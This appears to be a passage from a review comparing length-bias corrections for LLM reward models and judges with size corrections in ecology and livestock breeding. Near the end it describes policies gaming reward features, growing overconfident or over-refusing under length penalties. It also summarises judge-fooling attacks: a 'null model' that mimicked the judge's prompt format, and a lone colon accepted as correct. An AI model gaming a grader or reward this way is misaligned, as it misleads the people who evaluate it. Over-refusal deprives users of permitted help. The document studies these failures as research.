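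Reversals are also more likely when a researcher compares two models or prompts and one almost always produces longer answers. The choice of model or prompt is then closely correlated with length, which raises the threshold. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reports a case in which GPT-4 was prompted to give detailed, relevant and logical answers. These answers beat GPT-4's ordinary ones on AlpacaEval 70 percent of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 49 percent. Human evaluators preferred the new answers in 67 percent of comparisons.

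### Length as a carrier of information

That paper explains such results by dividing quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer. The paper estimates it by conditional entropy, and it tends to rise with length.

Repeating GPT-4's answer three times added length but no information. The repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. Asking for detail increased the information mass, and the win rate rose to 66 percent. Asking for concise answers lowered the win rate to 16 percent.

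The paper nevertheless argues that an evaluation shouldn't favour a model for writing more. Its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, ranging from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compares each answer with a reference in the same length range. As a test of the benchmark, 25 people who work with language models voted on the answers. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 with three prompts.

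| Prompt | AlpacaEval: people | AlpacaEval: judge | AlpacaEval: judge, length-controlled | AdapAlpaca: people | AdapAlpaca: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rates differ from the human votes on AlpacaEval by 24, 7 and 17 points, and the paper concludes that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the voters compared answers of unequal length, so their votes reflect the total effect, which a length-controlled win rate isn't meant to reproduce. The votes on AdapAlpaca are a fairer standard, and the win rates differ from them by only 6, 2 and 10 points.

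Part of the criticism holds even after this comparison. For concise answers from Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, the length-controlled win rate is still 18 and 22 points, respectively, above the win rate from human votes on AdapAlpaca.

Matching by length has its own weaknesses. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 40-word answer is still compared with one more than three times as long. In the longest range, GPT-4 may have padded its references to reach 800 words. These references beat GPT-4's ordinary answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for references of 600–800 words. A model that writes very long answers could therefore be compared with weaker references.

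The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much of a training gain depends on length. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, while its answers grew from 184 to 267 words. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, but the exact share is uncertain because the two benchmarks use different reference answers.

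### The same content in fewer words

In Kim and colleagues' causal graph, content and length both cause the response and may affect each other, and the response determines the reward. The earlier *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) had drawn length as a confounder that distorts what the reward model learns about human preferences. The newer graph lets researchers ask more precisely how the reward would change if the same content took fewer words. Kim and colleagues count it as bias when a reward model prefers a longer answer with worse content.

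GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details. A pair counted as biased if more than half of the comparisons with meaning-preserving rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47 percent) were biased.

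That figure may overstate the bias, because a weak reward model could reverse its choice after almost any rewrite. Rewrites that change neither meaning nor length would show how often this happens.

To correct the bias, the researchers shortened the longer answer to the length of the shorter one and trained the reward model to prefer the other answer to the shortened version. The new label comes from the reward model's preference at equal length, not from a person. If shortening removed useful detail, the model would be trained on the resulting preference as if it were a judgment of the original content. The researchers also trained the model to prefer original answers to degraded versions of the same length.

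The clearest test used votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 25 to 49 percent. This suggests that the model had largely lost its preference for length, but not that it could recognise the better answer, since a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100 percent. On RewardBench's chat category, accuracy fell from 72 to 49 percent, while the average over all categories rose from 49 to 51 percent.

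Results from policy training are more encouraging. The table compares policies with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| Odin | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Trained on rewritten pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The new reward model raised the ordinary win rate by four points even though answers became 45 percent shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the gain, because Odin's answers were about as short and won far less often.

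### Length as part of the request

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that users sometimes ask for a particular length. If a user sets a 150-word limit, an answer that respects it is better for doing so, but a reward corrected to ignore length would give no credit for this. The paper counts a preference for length as bias when it has nothing to do with the request.

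Their first experiments show how little some reward models depend on the prompt. They trained six on conversations from OpenAssistant and then replaced each test prompt with a meaningless one. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models chose the same answer in 88 to 92 percent of cases. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right for 60 percent of the test pairs, which is more accurate than three of the six models were with the real prompts. Yet when only one of two suitable answers met a stated length limit, the models chose it only about half the time.

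The proposed method keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. For a preferred answer of 200 words, it might add a 150-word limit to the prompt and train the model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. For a rejected answer, it adds a limit that the answer satisfies and trains the model to score the answer higher under the new prompt. Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so a general preference for long answers can't help the model choose.

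To test quality separately, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the preferred answer shorter and once with it longer. The ordinary reward models were right in 54 to 61 percent of these pairs, Odin in 56 to 68 percent, and the new models in 70 to 73 percent. Removing either half of the new models' training data lowered their accuracy to about the level of the ordinary models or below it.

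The researchers also applied the method to DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way won 64 percent of comparisons with its starting version, and its average answer length was 205. After ordinary DPO, the figures were 43 percent and 248. However, the method teaches a reward model about explicit length limits, and most prompts contain none. Bu and colleagues address unstated length preferences, which vary from prompt to prompt, by learning how much length should count for each one.

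### What counts as bias

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view of length. Their method, DIR, trains a reward model to predict human preferences while reducing the mutual information between its choices and length. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, including curved relations that a correlation can miss. Yet they observe that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words. If better answers are longer, a reward with no dependence on length must penalise length at equal quality, as the residual index does. The developer can set the weight on the mutual-information penalty so that some dependence on length remains.

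*One Bias After Another* requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is the same, so that a wrong answer can't win by being wordy. It explicitly rejects length neutrality as a general goal. Its standard works well for mathematics, where a writer can shorten or lengthen a solution without making it wrong. It is harder to apply to advice or explanation, where a correct answer can still leave out something useful.

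The definitions can conflict on a single pair of answers. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. One answer gives a working method in 100 words. Another gives the same method and adds 250 words of sound advice on dried stains, and the reward model scores the longer answer higher.

| Approach | Is the preference for the longer answer a bias? |
|---|---|
| AdapAlpaca | The extra advice adds to quality, but a fair evaluation would compare the answer with a reference of 200–400 words |
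| Rewritten pairs | Yes, if the preference reverses when a rewrite fits all the advice into 100 words |
| Response-conditioned training | Not if the advice explains the preference, but the shorter answer should win if the user set a limit of 150 words |
| DIR | Training discourages the preference to the extent that it depends on length, even if the advice is useful |

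## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

The usual check on a length correction is whether the corrected scores still correlate with length. A ratio can fail this check, as it did in the ten-case example where division created a correlation of −0.675. Even for ratios, Allison and colleagues call the absence of a correlation only "a minimum criterion". Regression residuals can't fail it, because the least-squares slope is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length:

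covariance(score − slope × length, length) = covariance(score, length) − slope × variance(length) = 0

Residuals are uncorrelated with length in the data used to fit the regression line, whether the slope reflects bias, quality or both. Replacing every reward with a random number would also bring the correlation near zero, so a near-zero correlation does not show that the correction worked.

Repeating the check on new responses is more informative, because the correlation can then differ from zero. But this tests only whether the slope carries over to new data, and a slope that includes part of the effect of quality may do so perfectly.

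Zero correlation with the measured covariate also doesn't guarantee that the effect of size is gone. *Assessing the heritability of body condition in birds* found that a condition index for great tits can still contain variation due to body size. Body size may be heritable, so a biologist could mistake inherited size for inherited condition.

Conversely, a useful correction can fail the check. The scaled mass index uses a steeper line than least squares, so it always leaves a negative correlation with length. On log scales, if r is the correlation between mass and length, the correlation between the index and length is:

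−√((1 − r)/2)

For the house sparrows, where r was 0.78, this gives −0.33. Anyone using the check would always reject the scaled mass index in favour of residuals, without any evidence about which better indicates an animal's condition.

### Body condition and measured fat

Ecologists can check a correction against measured fat, because condition usually means energy reserves and fat is the main reserve. Measuring fat directly normally means killing the animal. In a study of crickets, Kelly, Tawes and Worthington (2014), in *Evaluating indices of body condition in two cricket species*, dried and weighed each insect, dissolved its fat in petroleum ether for 12 hours, then dried and weighed it again to find the mass of fat lost. Many ecologists skip this check and use indices that *Evaluating the validity of using unverified indices of body condition* (2009) calls "unverified".

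Green asked in 2001 whether residuals of mass on length measure condition or generate spurious results. The same year, Schulte-Hostedde, Millar and Hickling compared residuals with measured fat in five species (*Evaluating body condition in small mammals*), and they defended residuals again in 2005. Peig and Green replied in 2009 that such tests had used the wrong standard, the total amount of fat, which tends to be greater in large animals. An index that still favours large animals will therefore seem to predict fat well.

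Peig and Green re-analysed data on small mammals, starlings and snakes, using the relative size of fat and other body components as the standard. The scaled mass index did better than residuals in all seven species and in 19 of 20 analyses. But this standard may favour their index. They recommend scaling fat by the same formula as body mass, so any error in an animal's length shifts both numbers in the same direction. This is Pearson's problem of the common divisor, and it is worse for the index with the steeper slope.

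In *Which body condition index is best?*, Labocha, Schutz and Hayes (2013) tested many indices on 35 female and 36 male house mice. The table shows the share of variance in females' fat that each predictor explained, for three ways of expressing fat. The figures include a penalty for extra predictors, so they can fall slightly below zero.

| Predictor | Total fat | Fat adjusted for body length | Fat as a percentage of mass |
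|---|---|---|---|
| Best multiple regression | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Body mass alone | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Log mass / log length | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Residuals of mass on length | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Scaled mass index | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Uncorrected body mass predicted total fat better than any index did, which supports Peig and Green's objection to judging indices by total fat. Once the researchers adjusted fat for length, body mass predicted it worst, and residuals did slightly better than the scaled mass index, though a gap of 0.05 means little with 35 mice. Among males, the best regression explained only 27 percent of the variance in total fat, and no index explained more than 13 percent.

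Much of the multiple regressions' advantage came from an extra measurement, hip girth, which adds information about fat that no combination of mass and length can provide. *Which body condition index is best?* recommends considering multiple regression as a general alternative to condition indices.

In *Inferring condition in wild mammals*, Wishart, Guerrero-Chacón and colleagues (2024) used magnetic resonance to measure fat in live wild red squirrels, prairie dogs and ground squirrels. The condition indices correlated more consistently with lean mass than with fat, and never predicted either better than body mass alone did. They followed fat most closely in prairie dogs about to hibernate, which carried some 500 grams of it, about a third of their weight. Red squirrels, which store food instead, carried about 7 grams. The indices were again tested against the total amount of fat or lean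 tissue, so the result shows that they predict reserves poorly, but not that size correction is pointless.

*Measurement versus estimation of condition in snakes*, an older study, used measured fat both to test an index and to build one. In northern water snakes, residuals explained less than half the variance in the percentage of fat. If longer snakes are fatter, subtracting the fitted line removes some of the fat that the index should detect. The researchers instead predicted each snake's lean mass and subtracted it from body mass, which gave an index that explained 70 percent of the variance. *Unlocking the Critic* took a similar approach to rewards when it estimated the length trend from attempts known to be correct or incorrect.

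### Three answers about the same crickets

Kelly and colleagues first tested the indices on crickets whose fat had been measured. In 189 field crickets, fat (scaled for size) correlated at 0.06 with the scaled mass index and −0.12 with residuals, neither significant. Among males alone, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.44. In house crickets, the scaled mass index correlated at −0.32 with fat, so the insects in apparently better condition tended to be leaner. Kelly and colleagues still consider the index suitable for house crickets, provided users remember that the relation is negative, but this seems generous because the index explains a tenth of the variance in fat.

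They then applied three methods to 174 field crickets raised on a good or a poor diet in an earlier experiment. F compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, so a larger F is stronger evidence of an effect.

| Method | Effect of sex | Effect of diet |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled mass index | None detected (F = 2.0, p = 0.158) | None detected (F = 1.3, p = 0.260) |
| Residuals | Males in better condition (F = 5.4, p = 0.022) | Not significant (F = 3.0, p = 0.087) |
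| ANCOVA | None detected (F = 1.3, p = 0.258) | Good diet far better (F = 132.4, p < 0.001) |

An ecologist could draw three different conclusions from these results. But the ANCOVA row conflicts with other figures in the same study. Kelly and colleagues also ran an ANCOVA on each factor separately, with body length in the model, and found p = 0.023 for sex and p = 0.066 for diet, almost the same as the results from the residuals.

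The order of the terms may explain the discrepancy. Some statistical software assigns each factor only the variation it explains beyond the factors entered before it. If diet comes before body length, its share also includes the mass it adds by making the crickets larger. The study's other figures allow a rough check. Diet alone accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in mass, and about 24 percent remains after length, sex and diet. Dividing the first figure by the second and adjusting for sample size gives an F of about 125, close to the published 132.4. The third answer is therefore probably the result of an error in the analysis, and ANCOVA and residuals broadly agree.

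The remaining disagreement comes from the slope. On log scales, the good diet raised body mass about 2.3 times as much as body length, so the well-fed crickets look better for their size if the slope is below 2.3 and worse if it is above. The residuals used a slope of 2.01 and the scaled mass index used 2.64, from the crickets with measured fat, so their estimates of the diet effect have opposite signs. With a slope of 2.32, estimated from the experiment itself, the effect disappeared (F = 0.001).

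Kelly and colleagues attribute the apparent sex difference to the use of residuals, because the common line runs below the males' line and above the females'. But the gap between the males' and females' lines is the difference at equal size, which the analysis is supposed to detect. The sexes also had similar average lengths, and Ceyhan and Goad consider residuals safe in that case. Without fat measurements for these crickets, we can't tell whether the males had larger reserves.

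### Agreement with human votes

Researchers who correct LLM judges for length often use human votes as an outside standard. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 for length-controlled ones. The typical disagreement between the two rankings fell from about 3.8 places to about 2.2. The evidence for an improvement is only moderate, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 for the length-balanced win rate and 0.96 for a correction that divides win rates by a function of length.

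Voters may favour length too, which limits what this agreement can prove. Suppose the judge and the voters agree about quality but give length different weights:

judge's preference = quality + j × length

voters' preference = quality + v × length

Agreement is highest when the correction leaves the judge giving length the same weight as the voters, v. If both weights are positive, removing the effect of length completely improves agreement only when the judge's original weight, j, is more than twice v. Under this simple model, the rise to 0.98 suggests that the judge overvalued length much more than the voters did. It doesn't show that the voters were unbiased, and removing all of the judge's length bias could produce less agreement with them than leaving some in place.

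The value of v was probably above zero. Length was the strongest feature in the Arena's style control, although some of its effect may reflect useful content. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and warn that its voters may focus on surface features. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people in its data showed a preference for length similar to the judge's. Developers then exploited the judge's preference, probably further than human voters would have allowed.

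Dubois and colleagues used their concise and detailed prompts to test whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% |
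| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% |

The correction removed most of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but little of it for Claude 2.1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap grew slightly in percentage points, though it shrank relative to the win rates. A judge that picked winners at random would show no gap, so this test is informative only alongside evidence that the score still tracks quality.

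Neither test protects against a model built to deceive the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction. The text imitated the format of the judge's prompt, so the judge mistook it for the material it was supposed to grade. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval. A correlation across 38 ordinary models couldn't have revealed this weakness, because none of them gave answers of that kind.

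That attack targeted judges that are now old, but newer judges can also be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges checking answers against a reference solution often accepted a lone colon or an empty opening phrase as correct. Training a judge on such answers, labelled as wrong, nearly eliminated the errors. This training corrects a known weakness, but no fixed set of tests can rule out others.

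### Questions with known answers

Problems with known answers provide a stricter test than votes. *One Bias After Another* tested its five reward models on school mathematics. For each problem, the researchers took a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

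A reward model without length bias should be equally accurate with the concise and the verbose version. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers removed the length direction from the model's activations.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution: before → after | Verbose correct solution: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
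| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised verbosity. The Allen Institute's model preferred a wrong solution to a correct but wordy one in 44 percent of cases before the correction and about 25 percent after it. The improvement for Skywork Llama 8B was too small to be significant. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed for any of the four.

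The older DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell by 37 points, which is a sign that the correction worked. The model was no better than guessing when solutions were similar in length, so its original accuracy of 83.7 percent came from a preference for long answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy on verbose solutions would have rejected the correction for the model that needed it most.

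The design lacks verbose incorrect solutions. If these had been compared with concise correct ones, DeBERTa's bias would have led to repeated wrong choices instead of a high score. The comparison would also show whether the newer models penalize verbosity in general or specifically undervalue long correct solutions.

The researchers also found the direction using the same kind of mathematics problems they tested it on, so they checked for damage elsewhere. On RewardBench2, the average accuracy of the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for the Allen Institute's model. The researchers count a correction as harmless if they can rule out a loss of five points. But that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a reward model could pass this test and still drop several places.

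In a related experiment, they checked whether length was still detectable inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using a reward model's activations, removed the direction that the classifier relied on, and trained another. For the Allen Institute's model, the second classifier was hardly better than chance. For Skywork Qwen3-0.6B, it still ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77 percent of the time, so removing one direction had not removed all the information about length. This check is stricter than correlating length with the final score, although a reward model may hold information about length without using it.

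Most chatbot requests have no answer key. For open-ended instructions, *One Bias After Another* relies on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, so it uses one length correction to evaluate another.

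## What happens when a corrected score becomes the target?

If an ecologist uses too steep a line to correct the body mass of kangaroo rats for size, the error distorts the conclusions but doesn't affect the animals. A developer, by contrast, trains a policy to raise its corrected score, so any undeserved credit for length or brevity that the correction leaves will change the policy's responses. The relation between reward and length may then change too.

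Park and colleagues found in 2024 that the reward implied by ordinary DPO correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made responses shorter. But Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the implied reward across the policy's own responses in 11 of 12 settings.

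### Breeding for feed efficiency

Livestock breeding is the closest case in biology, because breeders score each animal and let the best scorers produce the next generation. Feed is a large part of the cost of raising animals, and the traditional measure of how well an animal uses it is the feed conversion ratio, the feed eaten divided by the weight gained. A pig that eats 2.5 kilograms for each kilogram it gains has a ratio of 2.5, and lower is better. According to *Genetic aspects of feed efficiency and reduction of environmental footprint in broilers*, Byerly proposed the ratio in 1941.

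Less feed or faster growth will lower the ratio, and a breeder who selects on it doesn't control which of the two changes. As van der Werf (2026) shows in *Including ratio traits in multiple trait selection*, the outcome depends on the genetic correlation r between feed intake and growth, and on how much each varies genetically in proportion to its mean. Let λ be this proportional variation for feed intake divided by that for growth. When breeders select for a low ratio, the changes, each in genetic standard deviations, are in the proportion:

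change in feed intake : change in growth = (r − λ) : (1 − λr)

If r and λ are both 0.7, feed intake doesn't change and all of the improvement comes from faster growth. If λ is 0.5, the animals eat more, even though the breeder selected for efficiency. In van der Werf's example from beef cattle, the ratio had a genetic correlation of 0.06 with feed intake and −0.65 with growth, so selecting on it would mostly make the cattle grow faster. *Application of Genetic, Genomic and Biological Pathways* warns that selecting pigs on the ratio can produce animals that are large at maturity and need a lot of energy just to maintain themselves.

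Researchers disagree about whether selection on the ratio acts mainly on the numerator or the denominator. *Assessment of residual body weight gain*, a study of turkeys, states that strong selection acts mainly on the numerator, feed intake, regardless of how the two traits vary. In the cattle example, selection acts mainly on the denominator. Van der Werf's formulas are approximations that work best when variation is small, so the result might differ under very strong selection.

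The ratio also fixes the rate at which breeders trade feed for growth. Suppose cattle eat 12 kilograms a day and gain 1.5, a ratio of 8. Selecting on the ratio then treats one extra kilogram of growth as worth eight kilograms of feed, whatever feed and beef cost. Gunsett found in a 1984 simulation that selecting on the ratio was less efficient than selecting on a weighted sum of the two traits. Dividing a reward by length would similarly penalize each extra token by the average reward per token, and that penalty would shift as the policy changed.

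In 1963, Koch and colleagues proposed an alternative called residual feed intake, which is the feed an animal eats minus the amount a regression predicts from its weight and growth. Because the residual is uncorrelated with weight and growth, *Application of Genetic, Genomic and Biological Pathways* argues that breeders can use it to reduce maintenance needs without changing size or production.

That lack of correlation holds for the animals as measured, but their offspring inherit only the genetic part. Let b_P be the slope of feed intake on growth among the measured animals, and b_G the slope among their genetic values. Then, with growth as the only predictor:

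genetic covariance of residual and growth = (b_G − b_P) × genetic variance of growth

If b_P is 2 and b_G is 3, animals with genes for fast growth tend to have high residuals, and selecting for low residuals slows the herd's growth. Kennedy and colleagues showed in 1993 that residual feed intake usually retains a genetic component due to production. A pooled slope fails in the same way when a developer applies it within prompts, because selection acts on a different source of variation from the one the slope describes.

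Van der Werf also shows that selecting on an index of the ratio and one of its components gives the same result as selecting on a weighted sum of feed intake and growth, if the weights are suitably adjusted. Earlier work had established a similar equivalence for residuals. The danger is in selecting on the corrected number alone. A breeder who knows the genetic variances and correlations can approximately predict the response to ratio selection, although *The genetic relationships between different definitions of emissions outputs*, a paper on methane from beef cattle, calls it unpredictable. Developers have no comparable estimates of the variances and correlations among the many features of a policy's responses.

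### Selecting guppies for relative brain size

A long-running guppy experiment, described in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, made a residual the direct target of selection. Each of the three replicates began with 75 breeding pairs. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They then regressed brain weight on body length, added the two parents' residuals, and bred from the offspring of the pairs in the top and bottom quarters. In later generations, they used the 30 pairs with the largest sums for the large-brained lines and the 30 with the smallest for the small-brained lines.

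The lines differed in relative brain size by 9 percent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*). Body size hardly changed. Rogell and colleagues list similar outcomes for selection on relative fin size in guppies, relative wing size in butterflies and the relative length of the mating organ in mosquitofish. So a residual can correct for its covariate as intended, even under selection.

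Other traits changed along with the brain. Male sexual traits were genetically linked to brain size, and Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found a link with proactive personality (*Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*). Brain size also affected survival among predators in females but not in males (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*).

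The effect on intelligence is less settled. Large-brained females did better in one learning task. Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a later test, brain size didn't predict the fish's learning strategies.

Selection on absolute brain size might have had many of the same side effects, so the correction didn't necessarily cause them, but it also didn't prevent changes in traits outside the index.

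### Removing length before training

A developer can also try to build a target that doesn't depend on the covariate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *ODIN*, separating length from quality inside the reward model. They argued that a slope estimated beforehand soon goes out of date, because the covariance between reward and length can keep changing as the policy changes.

As in ALBM, which later built on this design, the model has a quality head and a length head. Here their scores simply add up to the reward. Training fits the sum to human preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds a second loss:

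length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

Minimising this loss separates the two scores as in ALBM, and a third term again keeps the heads' weights at right angles. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both added terms, so the researchers normalise the weights. They discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. If better answers tend to be longer, this score undervalues them, as a residual would.

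Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B and used 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant. The quality score's correlation with length ended at −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But the reward model still favoured longer answers. It was right in 82.4 percent of pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 45.4 percent where they preferred the shorter. People chose the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. These figures imply that the corrected model chose it in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for the uncorrected model.

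The researchers compared policies at similar response lengths instead of applying a statistical length correction, much like comparing animals of equal size. They trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average response length, and compared the best scores at each length. Odin's policies scored higher at average lengths of 210 tokens or more under two training algorithms, even though the baselines included runs with a length penalty and had a larger tuning budget. Eight students compared selected policies with similar response lengths on 60 prompts per group and also preferred Odin's, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

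The later comparisons by Bu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues were less favourable to Odin, but neither is decisive. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Bu and colleagues compared policies after a fixed number of training steps, not at equal answer length. Kim and colleagues' Odin policy did worse than the model it started from, so their version may have failed to train properly.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

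All of these tests measured whether answers became shorter or better, and none measured whether the policy had learned to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues measured this in their GRPO experiment, in which length penalties made a small Llama model more confident and less accurate. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, and the rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. GRPO compared four responses to each prompt over 600 training steps. The researchers ran each penalty (0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens) with four random seeds, for twelve runs in total.

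They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and a probability that the answer was correct. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

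| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

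At 8 points, the changes in length, trivia accuracy, confidence and discrimination were all statistically significant. Sycophancy, in the last row, didn't change significantly. The damage appeared only with a penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in optimization pressure from length to confidence. Other researchers had found that reward models score otherwise identical answers higher when they state more confidence. Hedging also takes words, so a length penalty discourages it too. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether rewards for confidence drove the change. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. Hedging less doesn't obviously explain why the model got more trivia questions wrong.

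The penalty was also very strong. The largest one here was about 20 times the penalty that Huang and colleagues used, which comes to 0.4 points per 100 tokens at about four characters per token, although the reward models may use different scales. A milder penalty might have done less harm. The GR3 paper also found that subtracting penalties worsened task performance, and its method multiplies rewards instead.

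The evidence comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling questions can't explain an interval that wide, so the runs must have differed considerably. Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some outside support. They applied a fixed length penalty to three other models, and win rates still declined late in training as the policies became overcautious and refused too much. They showed this with examples and didn't measure it against an unpenalised policy.

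### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify such results by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed. A feature is spurious if it has no relation to true quality when the other features are held constant.

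| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A correction can also move between these cells when the developer estimates it from different data, such as human judgments instead of a language model's. Lamparth and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the data as a separate problem.

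They class the 8-point penalty as harmful substitution, using trivia accuracy as a proxy for true quality and treating confidence as the spurious feature. If they had used MMLU accuracy instead, the same run would count as neutral substitution. They didn't measure answer quality on requests like those used in training, and it may have improved as the answers became more concise.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

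Reward model benchmarks score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response.

The proof uses a simple reward with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality:

reward = length + confidence + quality

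Only quality matters to users. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence + quality. The starting model's own responses may have different correlations. Training on a reward raises the features in it, along with any features that correlate with them among those responses. Removing length from the reward therefore has these effects on the trained policy, if the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1:

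change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality)

| Starting model: length and confidence | Starting model: length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
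| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting model. They share the same test set, reward model and correction, so their benchmark scores are identical. The last row shows the familiar problem of a useful relation between length and quality, but here the relation that matters is among the policy's responses, which aren't in the test set.

Confidence falls in the table's substitution row, though the name suggests that pressure has moved onto it. The row still counts as substitution because the definition includes a change in either direction. This doesn't weaken the proof, because reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence would make confidence rise without changing the rest of the argument.

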